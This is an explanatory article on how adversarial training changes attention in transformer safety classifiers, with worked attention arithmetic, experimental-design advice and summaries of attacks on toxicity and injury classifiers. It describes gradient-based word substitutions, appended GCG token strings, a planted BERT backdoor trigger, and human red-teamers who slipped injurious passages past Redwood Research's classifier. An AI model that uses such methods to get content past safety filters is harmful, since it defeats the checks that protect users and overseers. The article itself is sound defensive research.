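# How adversarial training changes attention in a safety classifier

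## Attention, adversarial training and the claim to be tested

A safety classifier is a model that labels a text as harmful or harmless. Online platforms run toxicity classifiers on comments, and AI companies use similar models with chatbots to catch dangerous requests or prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or document for an AI system to follow). Most recent safety classifiers are transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. They are fairly easy to fool, because small rewordings that no human moderator would care about can change a correct label to a wrong one. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which engineers produce inputs that fool the classifier and then train it on them.

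People often explain the benefit of adversarial training in terms of attention, the mechanism that moves information between words inside a transformer. They say the training makes the classifier's attention heads put more weight on harmful words and less on irrelevant ones, so small rewordings no longer get harmful text past the classifier. This explanation is appealing partly because attention weights are easy to plot. It combines several claims that need different tests.

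### From text to verdict

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In the base version of BERT, a text model that Google released in 2018 and that is still widely used in this research, each vector has 768 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads, which mix information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector on its own. Both add their output to the incoming vector, so a token's vector gradually takes in more context. The base version has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

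BERT also places an extra token, the classification token, in front of the text. It represents no word, and its initial vector is the same for every input. After the last layer, a small output layer converts the token's final vector into a probability of harm. Any information about the text that affects this probability must therefore reach the classification token through an attention head in some layer.

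Newer safety classifiers are often built differently. Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta with 1,024 heads, generates the word "safe" or "unsafe" as its first output, so the verdict comes from the last position in the text. The arithmetic inside a head is the same, but each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it.

### One row of attention

For every token, a head multiplies the token's vector by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Stack these as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and write $d$ for the length of a key. The head then computes

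$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

The product $QK^{\top}$ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is large when the two point the same way. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ stops these scores from growing just because the vectors have more entries. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials in its row, so the weights in a row are positive and sum to 1. Multiplying by $V$ gives each token a weighted average of the value vectors.

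The example below uses the text "what an idiot" and the classification token's row. Its numbers are invented, with $d = 4$ (BERT's heads use 64) and a query of (1, 0, 1, 1). It leaves out the separator token that BERT puts at the end.

| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| classification token | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.21 |
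| what | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| an | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.13 |
| idiot | (2, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.58 |

So 58% of what this head delivers to the classification token comes from the position of "idiot". Researchers studying BERT classifiers tend to focus on the classification token's row of attention weights. *HateXplain* (2020), for instance, introduced a hate-speech dataset whose annotators highlighted the words that justified each label, and compared the highlighting with this row from heads in BERT's last layer.

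An attention weight of 0.58 on "idiot" does not mean that the word accounts for 58% of the verdict. If the value vector at that position is close to zero, the head takes almost nothing from it despite the high weight. In the upper layers, the vector at that position already contains information from neighboring tokens, so weight on it is partly weight on them. The weight also describes only one of the classifier's 144 heads. Influence, meaning how much the classifier's output changes when someone removes, replaces or inserts a token, has to be measured separately.

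### Small edits and training against them

An adversarial example is an altered input that the classifier mislabels even though the correct label has not changed. In an example from *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025), a toxicity classifier correctly flagged "Your observations are consistent with those of most imbeciles" but passed the sentence as non-toxic when "terms" replaced "observations". The new version is clumsier but no less insulting, and it still contains the word "imbeciles". Errors also occur in the other direction. A complaint that the immigration system in the USA "is full of absurdities" was labelled toxic only after "USA" was changed to "us".

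The attack chose replacements systematically, using the classifier's gradients, which show how the loss (the training penalty for a wrong answer) responds to small changes in the input. Furniturewala and Zubiaga ran it on 7,400 test texts for each of four classifiers. These were BERT and its close relative RoBERTa, each in one version for human-written comments and one for machine-generated statements about minority groups. The attack succeeded on between 32.6% and 69.1% of the texts.

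Adversarial training builds such an attack into the training loop. Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?*, state the standard objective:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell\big(f_{\theta}(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big).$$

Here $x_i$ is a training text in the form of word vectors, $y_i$ its correct label, $f_\theta$ the classifier with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ the loss. The perturbation $\delta$ can be any vector in the set $\Delta$, which typically contains all vectors of length at most $\epsilon$. The inner maximization finds the perturbation that gives the highest loss, and the outer minimization adjusts the parameters to lower that loss. With $\epsilon = 0$, this is ordinary training.

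Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so practitioners approximate it. Close to $x_i$, the loss changes by roughly $g \cdot \delta$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Among all perturbations of length $\epsilon$, the one that points along $g$ makes this product largest, which gives

$$\delta^{*} = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}.$$

Stronger versions take several smaller steps, recompute the gradient each time, and scale $\delta$ back to length $\epsilon$ whenever it grows longer than that. Many recipes also include ordinary examples. For example, in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) minimized $(1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$, a weighted sum of the loss on ordinary text and the loss under attack.

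The formula does not distinguish between perturbing word vectors and substituting words, a difference that matters for text. Perturbing word vectors shifts each token's vector slightly in whatever direction raises the loss, and the result usually corresponds to no word. Substituting words swaps tokens for other real words, so an attacker could type the result. *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?* (Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) illustrates substitution with a sentence in which "waiter" becomes "waitress" and "problems" becomes "qualms". Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that perturbed word vectors are not valid adversarial examples for language, and that researchers often use them to improve accuracy on ordinary text. A classifier that withstands one kind of attack may therefore fail against the other, so a figure for robust accuracy means little unless its author names the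 attack.

### Taking the claim apart

There is some reason to expect attention to be involved. *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention* (2023) compared texts with their attacked versions and found clear differences in which tokens received high attention. When the researchers ran an attacked text with attention weights copied from the original text, the classifier often returned to the correct label. If attacks work by misdirecting attention, adversarial training might work by making it more stable. This is a guess, though, because the experiment tested the effect of attacks, not of training.

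Testing the guess requires two definitions. A safety keyword is a word that typically signals harm in a given task, such as "imbeciles" for a toxicity filter. Researchers have to fix the list of keywords before they examine any attention weights. Otherwise they could count any word that received high attention as a keyword. A distractor token is one whose presence should not change the correct label, like "observations" in the sentence above. The two categories can overlap. In "I killed the background process", the word "killed" may well be on a violence filter's keyword list, but it should not lead the filter to label the sentence harmful.

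With these terms, the popular account comes apart into four claims:

1. Attention moves toward safety keywords.
2. Distractor tokens lose influence on the verdict.
3. The move in attention causes the gain in robustness.
4. The gain reflects a better grasp of harm, and not a shortcut, which is a surface cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what makes a text harmful.

Each can be true even if the next is false. To illustrate with invented numbers, the original classifier might give the earlier "imbeciles" sentence a toxicity score of 0.90, which drops to 0.40 when "terms" replaces "observations". Any score above 0.50 counts as toxic.

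Suppose that after adversarial training one head's weight on "imbeciles" has risen from 0.30 to 0.60, but the swap still lowers the score to 0.40. Attention has moved toward the keyword, yet the distractor affects the score as much as before. Perhaps other heads carry the difference between "observations" and "terms" to the classification token.

Now suppose the training went better and the swap lowers the score only to 0.88. Attention has also shifted, and an engineer tests whether this explains the improvement by running the new classifier with the old classifier's attention weights. The swap still barely lowers the score, so the improvement must come from somewhere else. The feed-forward networks might now give the two words nearly identical vectors, in which case the shift in attention was a side effect.

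Finally, suppose that restoring the old attention weights brings the failure back. That is decent evidence that the shift in attention caused the gain. But the same classifier also gives 0.90 to "Please stop calling my students imbeciles" and 0.10 to "Your observations are about what I would expect from someone like you". It now detects a single word, so it is very robust against an attacker who rewrites the rest of the sentence, but it is no better at recognizing insults than it was before.

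Such a classifier is also vulnerable to attacks that replace the keyword. *Disentangled Text Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Perspective for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) shows a BERT sentiment classifier that relied mostly on the word "hopeless" and made a wrong prediction when an attack replaced it. The classifier was vulnerable because it focused on that word, even though it was the right one. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that language-model agents also used keyword-matching as a shortcut after training meant to defend them against attacks.

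### What kinds of model the evidence covers

A full head-by-head comparison of a text safety classifier before and after adversarial training is hard to find. Each existing study lacks at least one part of this comparison, and most use models that are small by current standards.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga come closest to comparing attention heads before and after adversarial training. They switched off each head in turn in BERT and RoBERTa toxicity classifiers, and in Llama Guard 2, to see which ones the classification depended on. They also produced adversarially trained versions of the BERT and RoBERTa classifiers and compared their accuracy under attack, but did not publish head-by-head results for those versions.

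Other work compares the behavior of safety classifiers before and after adversarial training. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, trained DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, to detect whether the next sentence of a story injures a character. Three rounds of adversarial training doubled the time that contractors with a rewriting tool needed to fool it, from 13 minutes to 26. That is solid evidence of greater robustness against this sort of attacker, but it doesn't show what changed inside the classifier. Pruksachatkun and colleagues came a little closer to showing this by measuring how strongly gender words influenced a BERT toxicity classifier with and without training on random word substitutions. Their result is relevant to distractors, but it doesn't show whether attention changed.

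Most comparisons of attention itself come from other kinds of model. Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, found what they call cleaner attention after adversarial training, which is about the closest published result to the popular account. Their models were recurrent networks, an older design that processes text word by word, with a single attention mechanism on top. Their own method added adversarial noise to the attention scores rather than the word vectors, and they left BERT and multi-head attention to future work. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, studied an image classifier and averaged over all the heads in a layer, so opposite shifts in two heads could cancel out. They also trained on blurred and noisy images rather than images an attacker had optimized against the model.

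The closest findings on text transformers give reason to doubt that adversarial training concentrates attention on keywords. Ebrahimi and colleagues studied BERT classifiers for topic, subjectivity and sentiment. They concluded that ordinary fine-tuning lets a few words dominate the sentence and that adversarial training reduces those words' influence, although they measured gradients and not attention weights. *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification* (2022), which adapts a language model through a short learned prefix, reports that its defense evened out attention in the final layer on attacked movie reviews. Neither study involved a safety classifier, and individual words may well matter more for identifying harmful content than for identifying news topics.

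Head-level analysis of altered text classifiers is feasible. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) analyzes attention heads in BERT models with a planted trigger word. In its example, a head that attends to "brilliant" in a clean review switches to the trigger, "entirely", when that word appears. But this training teaches a model to obey a distractor, which is the opposite of what a defender wants.

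Elimadi ran the best-controlled comparison. Starting from one checkpoint of GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter language model, Elimadi continued training one version with adversarial perturbations and another without them, on the same text in the same order. Elimadi then compared the networks of attention heads and feed-forward layers that each version used to complete a sentence with the right person's name. A study of safety classifiers could use almost the same design.

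## Training two classifiers that can be compared

Adversarial training teaches a pretrained model both the task and how to resist attacks. Comparing plots of its attention from before and after training therefore isn't enough to test the claim, because we can't tell which of the two changed the attention.

Ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training on labelled examples, changes attention even without adversarial training. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) compared each BERT head's attention weights before and after fine-tuning, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the pattern stays the same and lower if it changes. *DeformAr* (2025) made the same comparison in a BERT model trained to find names in text. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, reports that fine-tuning changed attention most in the last two layers, where it shifted toward the separator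 token.

*75 Languages, 1 Model* (2019) reports that BERT's attention strongly favored punctuation before fine-tuning on grammatical analysis, and did so much less afterwards. The researchers judged this by inspecting attention maps by eye, and the training involved no adversarial examples. But commas are usually distractor tokens for a toxicity classifier, so after adversarial training the same maps would have looked like good evidence that the model had learned to ignore irrelevant tokens.

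Additional training can change robustness too. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to detect hate speech, political bias and gender bias. Some were trained only on the target dataset, and others were trained on related data first. For BERT on gender bias, the extra training raised accuracy from 76.8% to 77.8%, but also raised the success rate of word-substitution attacks from 43.6% to 55.8%. It made most of the smaller models more vulnerable and a few larger ones less vulnerable. If one classifier gets more training than the other, the extra training may therefore explain a difference in robustness, rather than the adversarial examples.

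### The control arm, the noise arm and the seeds

A fair comparison starts from a single checkpoint, a saved copy of a classifier that already performs the task. The adversarial arm and the control arm both continue training from that copy for the same number of steps, on the same texts in the same order, with the same optimizer settings. Only the adversarial arm adds attacks. Elimadi trained matched GPT-2 models this way.

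Even when both classifiers train for the same number of steps, the adversarial one usually processes twice as many texts, because most recipes compute the loss on both an ordinary text and an attacked copy of it. For attacks on word vectors, the easiest solution is to run the adversarial training code for both classifiers and set $\epsilon = 0$ for the control, which then trains on two unperturbed copies of each text.

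Attacks that produce new texts would enlarge the training set, so Ziegler and colleagues removed a random ordinary text for every adversarial one they added, keeping the total at 166,210 for every classifier. The later classifiers were still trained on more harmful texts, because injuries appeared in 10% of the ordinary texts and 62% of the adversarial texts from the last round. A stricter control would also match the share of harmful texts.

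The comparison should also include a classifier trained on harmless variation, such as paraphrases that were not chosen to fool it. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, trained BERT on movie reviews translated into German and back. This lowered the success rate of their word-substitution attack from 42.9% to 33.1%, while training on the attack itself lowered it to 12.7%. Part of the apparent benefit of adversarial training may therefore come from seeing each text in more than one wording.

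For attacks on word vectors, the equivalent is an arm with random perturbations of the same length $\epsilon$. If a head changes in the same way in this arm, the change is a response to noise in general. Random noise is much weaker than an attack, and the reason is geometric. An attack along the gradient $g$ raises the loss by about $\epsilon\lVert g\rVert$. A random direction in $D$ dimensions is almost at right angles to $g$, and its typical effect is only

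$$\frac{\epsilon\lVert g\rVert}{\sqrt{D}}.$$

A text of 100 tokens with 768 numbers each has 76,800 dimensions, so the attack is about 277 times as effective.

*Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) compared adversarial training with training that adds random noise instead. On ordinary text, its movie-review classifier had an error rate of 7.39% with neither method, 7.20% with random noise and 6.21% with adversarial training. Random noise gave about a sixth of the improvement that adversarial training did. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) reports a similar gap, with 6.74% for random noise and 6.12% for adversarial training. Both papers used recurrent networks and measured errors on ordinary text, so they don't show how much robustness noise would provide.

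Finally, every arm needs several seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the texts. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-style models that differed only in their seeds. They matched each head in one model with the most similar head in the same layer of another. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. These models started from different random weights, so classifiers that share a pretrained model should differ less, but *A Primer in BERTology* reports significant variation between fine-tuned BERT models too. Researchers can't simply ignore the unstable heads, because Bali and colleagues found that in deeper layers these heads mattered more than others in the same layer.

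Three seeds per arm, a common choice, are too few for a search through all the heads. Suppose adversarial training has no systematic effect, and each head's weight on keywords moves up or down at random. With three seeds, a head has a 1 in 4 chance of moving the same way every time, so about 36 of BERT's 144 heads will appear to show a consistent effect. Five seeds reduce the number to about nine, and ten reduce it to less than one. Each seed should cover the whole process, including the fine-tuning that produces the shared checkpoint, and the arms should use the same seeds so that researchers can compare their runs in pairs.

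### What different attacks could teach attention

The cheapest recipe is the fast gradient method, or FGM, which Miyato and colleagues introduced for text. It strings all the word vectors of a text together into one long vector $x$ and takes the single gradient step described earlier, here written with the probability $p$ of the correct label $y$:

$$\delta = -\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x;\hat\theta).$$

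The minus sign points the perturbation in the direction that lowers this probability. The hat on $\theta$ means training treats the parameters as constants while it builds the perturbation. A second pass through the network then computes the loss at $x + \delta$, and the optimizer reduces the sum of this loss and the ordinary loss.

The length $\epsilon$ is shared across the whole text, and words with larger gradients get more of it. Suppose the three words in "what an idiot" have gradient lengths of 2, 3 and 6. The total length is $\sqrt{4+9+36} = 7$, so with $\epsilon = 0.7$ the words move by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. FGM therefore makes the largest change to the word the classifier is most sensitive to, which in a toxicity filter will often be the keyword. This is a reason to expect training to spread the classifier's reliance over more words, which is the opposite of the popular account. It also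 fits the finding by Ebrahimi and colleagues that adversarial training reduced the influence of dominant words.

FGM can also work without changing attention. The network that Miyato and colleagues trained had no attention mechanism, but its word vectors changed visibly. In the baseline model, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbor of "good", presumably because the two words appear in similar sentences. After adversarial training, it was the nineteenth. Miyato and colleagues rescaled the word vectors because the model could otherwise make them so long that a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ would no longer matter. They said they intended the method to improve accuracy, not to serve as a defense.

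Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the multi-step version:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\big(\delta + \mu\,\nabla_\delta\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big).$$

The step size is $\mu$, and $\Pi$ shortens $\delta$ if it is longer than $\epsilon$. *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) starts from a small random $\delta$ and takes three steps, with $\epsilon = 0.003$. Each step after the first uses a gradient computed with the attention weights that the previous step changed. PGD can therefore misdirect attention over several steps in ways that FGM's single step would miss, so it is the better choice for testing whether heads learn to resist misdirection.

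Some newer recipes apply PGD to the vectors in a middle layer, including one in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The heads below that layer never receive a perturbed input, so a study of heads has to state where the perturbation entered. He and colleagues also distinguish two ways a perturbation can reach the final token. It can change the attention weights or the value vectors that those weights average. Training could reduce the damage done through the value vectors without changing the attention weights.

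A2T, Yoo and Qi's method for automatic word substitution, ranks the words of a text by the size of the loss gradient at each word's vector. It then replaces them one at a time with synonyms, keeping a replacement only if it is the same part of speech and a separate language model scores the new text as similar in meaning. Yoo and Qi trained for one ordinary epoch (a pass through the data) and three adversarial ones, generating new attacks on 20% of the texts before each adversarial epoch.

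A2T begins with the most influential words, so it will often replace the keyword. The classifier would then learn that synonyms of an insult are also insults, which is useful but doesn't require it to ignore anything. To study distractors directly, researchers could forbid changes to the keywords. They should also choose the source of synonyms carefully. In a variant of A2T, BERT proposed words that fit the context, and this tended to lower accuracy on ordinary text. A word can fit the context and still reverse the meaning. If "experts" replaces "imbeciles" and the label remains "toxic", the classifier trains on a wrong label.

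Unlike these methods, human attackers can rewrite a sentence so that the harm is only implied. Their examples could force a classifier to combine clues from several places in the text. But these examples are expensive, and people have habits that a classifier can learn to detect.

### Checks to pass before looking at any head

The two classifiers should perform about equally well on ordinary text. Otherwise, a difference in attention may only reflect that one is better at the task. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this when harmful text is rare. Furniturewala and Zubiaga used comments of which 7.9% were toxic, and their classifiers reached 93–95% accuracy, but labelling every comment non-toxic would have scored 92.1%. On a test set with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, the same classifiers scored only 78–80%.

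The arms also need comparable thresholds. A threshold is the score above which a text counts as harmful. Suppose adversarial training only adds 0.2 to every score. At a threshold of 0.50, the classifier now catches an attacked insult whose score rose from 0.40 to 0.60, so it looks more robust. But it also flags a harmless complaint whose score rose from 0.35 to 0.55. To avoid this misleading comparison, researchers can use separate ordinary data to set each arm's threshold so that every arm flags the same share of harmless texts, for example 5%. They then keep each threshold fixed for all attacks.

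Once the thresholds are set, the adversarial arm should have higher robust accuracy than both the control and the noise arm. Many papers instead report an attack success rate, which often counts only texts that the classifier got right before the attack. When it does, robust accuracy is the accuracy on ordinary text multiplied by the share of attacks that fail. A classifier with 90% accuracy on ordinary text and a 30% attack success rate has a robust accuracy of $0.90 \times 0.70 = 63\%$.

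A classifier can score high on robust accuracy without being robust. Training sometimes distorts the loss around each text so that the gradient no longer points toward real weaknesses. A one-step attack then fails, although damaging perturbations of the same size still exist. *Fast is better than free* (2020) calls a sudden version of this "catastrophic overfitting". Image classifiers trained on one-step attacks dropped to 0% accuracy under PGD. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), the collapse came around epoch 13. Accuracy under the one-step attack jumped at the same time, so testing only with the training attack would have shown a large improvement. FGM training can break down on text as well, as it did for Furniturewala and Zubiaga on one of their datasets.

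The remedy is to test with a much stronger attack of the same size. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) used PGD with 50 steps and ten random starting points. If this does only slightly more damage than a single-step attack, the defense is probably real. Another warning sign is a random attack that beats a gradient attack. In one of He and colleagues' defended models, random tokens at the end of the text succeeded 38% of the time, while tokens chosen with gradients succeeded only 26% of the time. They suggest that the random tokens succeeded because of a bias toward one of the labels. The pattern is therefore worth investigating, but it doesn't by itself prove that the gradients are misleading.

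The last check is to test both classifiers on an attack that was not used in training. Without it, a change in attention may be specific to one attack program.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

The best-known attempt to use human attackers to make a safety classifier robust is the 2022 project by Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Their classifier had 304 million parameters and judged each proposed sentence together with the three before it. Contractors supplied the correct labels.

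The team trained a baseline on fan fiction, then attacked it in three rounds, retraining after each round on everything collected so far. First, contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier misclassified as safe, which gave 1,492 training examples. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, then paraphrased such passages, and the team kept 12,514 paraphrases that still fooled the classifier. In the last round, contractors produced 4,904 more examples with a rewriting tool. The tool highlighted the words with the largest gradients and suggested replacements for any word they clicked, sorted by how much each replacement lowered the injury score.

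The training doubled the time that attackers with this tool needed, from 13 minutes to 26, and raised the time for attackers without it from 20 minutes to 44. Performance on ordinary stories hardly changed. The baseline and the final classifier each missed two of 2,447 injuries and rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages. This required thresholds of only about 0.2%. The team set each threshold as low as it could while human raters still found the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones.

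The successful attacks also became less blatant. In the worst of ten sampled baseline failures, a character has plainly lost a hand. In the worst of ten sampled failures of the final classifier, a woman in the afterlife sees her father smiling at her, which implies that he has died.

The team later said that its first public account had been too positive. Adversarial training had not reduced failures on randomly sampled stories, and glaring failures remained. One researcher took about 40 minutes to produce a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier put the probability of injury at 0.10%. The classifier had not learned the adversarial examples well either. At a threshold of 0.5, it called more than 99% of the held-out examples from the rewriting tool harmless, though most of them described injuries.

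The researchers suspected that much of the measured gain came from recognizing signs of their contractors' attacks. That would be a serious problem for a study of attention, because attention heads might shift toward those signs, and a researcher who saw that shift alongside the longer attack times could mistake it for a better understanding of injury.

### How far robustness carries over

Early results on unseen attacks were inconsistent. Yoo and Qi trained BERT with A2T and tested it with four other word-substitution attacks. On long movie reviews, the success rate of one of these, TextFooler, fell from 85.0% to 66.0%. On short ones it barely moved, from 91.6% to 90.6%. Altinisik and colleagues repeated the test on long reviews and found the reverse, with TextFooler's success rising from 80.6% to 86.5% after A2T training. They also compared several kinds of training on the same reviews:

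| Training | Accuracy on ordinary text | Average success of four attacks | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.49% | 63.8% | 79 minutes |
| Translation into another language and back | 93.44% | 41.6% | 211 minutes |
| A2T | 92.59% | 59.5% | 1,601 minutes |
| PGD on word vectors | 93.80% | 66.2% | 158 minutes |

PGD gave the best accuracy on ordinary text but did not improve overall robustness to word substitution. Its effect depended on the attack: the success rate of A2T fell from 59.5% to 43.0%, while that of TextFooler rose from 80.6% to 94.7%. The most robust classifier in the table was trained on back-translated text, without any attacks. This is a strong reason to include a paraphrase arm, since without one a researcher might credit A2T with an improvement that ordinary rewording would have exceeded.

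Adversarial training has worked better on larger language models, at least against attacks that append text instead of replacing words. He and colleagues tested movie-review classifiers trained with other researchers' methods. They used an attack called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to choose a string of tokens to add to the end of a text. The attack succeeded 97% of the time against an undefended 8-billion-parameter model. Training with PGD on word vectors reduced this to 8%, and training with PGD on a middle layer reduced it to 2%, although neither classifier had been trained on added tokens. The difference from the BERT results could come from model size, perturbation size or the kind of attack, since the two studies differ in all three.

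Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They trained classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters on GCG attacks, adding 200 new adversarial examples per round. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. The trained classifiers also resisted a stronger version of GCG and a weaker attack that builds its adversarial string differently.

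Robustness depended heavily on where the attack added its tokens. In spam classifiers, when the attack inserted its string 90% of the way through the text, larger models kept most of their robustness and smaller ones kept less. When the string came at the beginning, no model was reliably robust, though Howe and colleagues ran that test with only one seed. A classifier that had learned to discount the last few tokens of a text would behave in much the same way. Its attention heads would put less weight on the attacker's distractor tokens, as the popular account predicts, but only when those tokens were at the end.

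## Measuring where attention goes

To test whether attention moved toward harmful words, researchers need to fix lists of keywords, distractors and control words in advance. A control word is a harmless word that matches a keyword in part of speech, position, number of tokens and approximate frequency. In "I will hurt you", "help" is a reasonable control for "hurt". If a head's weights on "hurt" and "help" both double after adversarial training, the head probably responds to verbs or to that position, and the change isn't evidence that attention moved toward harmful words.

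Position alone can produce convincing attention patterns. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark et al., 2019) reports nine BERT heads that put more than half of their attention on the token just before or just after the current one. The paper also tests how well single heads pick out grammatical relations. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head chose the right word 70.4% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a rule that always chose the next word.

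### Annotators mark different words

Keywords can come from a lexicon, which is a ready-made list of insults, slurs and threats, or from rationales, which are the words that human annotators marked as the reason for a label. A lexicon is easy to reproduce but ignores context, so "killed" counts as a keyword whether it refers to a person or a background process. Annotators take context into account because they mark words in a particular text, but they often disagree about which words to mark.

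*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports how much annotators agreed on which words to mark in two hate-speech datasets. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.49 for the three annotators per post in HateXplain and 0.62 for the two experts who marked Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. The number of words that both annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked, was 0.35 for HateXplain and 0.67 for the Brazilian comments.

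One of their examples is a HateXplain post that calls supporters of immigration "idiot liberal progressives". Its three annotators produce quite different keyword lists, depending on how many of them have to agree:

| Who marked the word | Words on the list |
|---|---|
| All three annotators | immigration, islamic, progressives, globalists |
| At least two | the same four, plus illegal, liberal |
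| At least one | the same six, plus culture, refugees, idiot |

Only one annotator marked "idiot", so a majority vote drops the one plain insult in the post. Suppose that after adversarial training a head moves its weight from "liberal" to "idiot". Its measured attention to keywords falls if researchers use the majority list, but stays the same if they use the longest list. The word "islamic" is on every list, although it is harmless in most texts. A classifier that attends more to "islamic" may have become worse for Muslim users, so researchers should list words for groups and topics separately from insults and threats.

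A compromise is to weight each word by the share of annotators who marked it, which gives "idiot" a weight of one third. Reporting the majority list and the longest list side by side is still useful. If attention moves toward the keywords on only one list, the result depends on how the annotators' marks were turned into a list.

Some harmful texts have no keywords. Muscato and colleagues asked five people to rate the words a model had highlighted in forty posts. One post made a sexist joke about girls joining the Boy Scouts to bring the others sandwiches. The five ratings of whether its highlighted words made sense ranged from 1 to 4 on a five-point scale, which is understandable because no single word in the joke is hateful. Texts like this belong in a separate group because they have no keywords on which to measure attention.

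Tokenizers also complicate the measurement by splitting rare words into pieces. This happened to about 8% of words in Clark and colleagues' data, and it probably happens more often to slang and creatively spelled insults. Clark and colleagues add up the weights on a word's pieces to get the attention to that word, and average the weights from its pieces to get the attention from it, so the attention from each word still sums to 1. If "imbeciles" splits into three pieces with weights of 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, the word gets 0.20.

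Summing attention over a word's tokens favors words with more tokens, because three tokens collect more weight than one even when a head attends to everything equally. A control word should therefore have as many tokens as its keyword. Attacks that change spelling make the bias worse. If "idiot" is one token and "id1ot" is three, an attack can raise the keyword's summed attention just by changing how the tokenizer splits it.

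### Mass, entropy and divergence

Write $a_j$ for the weight that the classification token gives to token $j$ in one head, and $K$ for the positions of the safety keywords. The keyword mass is the sum of the weights on those positions:

$$M_K = \sum_{j \in K} a_j.$$

Distractor mass is the same sum over the distractor tokens. Reporting mass per token, $M_K / |K|$, where $|K|$ is the number of positions in the set, also helps because a larger set collects more weight.

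Attention entropy measures how widely the row spreads:

$$H = -\sum_j a_j \ln a_j.$$

Entropy $H$ is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is 0 if one token gets all the weight, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, if all $n$ tokens get equal weight. An easier number to interpret is $e^H$, the number of tokens that would give the same entropy if they shared the weight equally.

These measures describe one classifier at a time. To see how far a row moved between two classifiers, researchers can use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let $p$ be the row before training, $q$ the row after it, and $m = (p+q)/2$ their average. Then

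$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac12 \sum_j p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{m_j} + \tfrac12 \sum_j q_j \ln\frac{q_j}{m_j}.$$

It is 0 for identical rows and at most $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Muscato and colleagues use this formula to compare a model's predicted labels with the spread of annotators' labels, and it works just as well for attention rows.

An invented example shows how these measures can disagree. In the text "I will hurt you lovely weather", "hurt" is the keyword and an attacker has added "lovely weather" as a distractor. The table gives the classification token's attention row in one head before adversarial training, and two rows the head might have afterwards.

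| | classification token | I | will | hurt | you | lovely | weather | separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| After, version A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| After, version B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

From these rows the measures are:

| Measure | Before | Version A | Version B |
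|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword mass | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Distractor mass | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Distractor mass per token | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.77 | 1.63 | 1.33 |
| Divergence from the row before | 0 | 0.030 | 0.045 |

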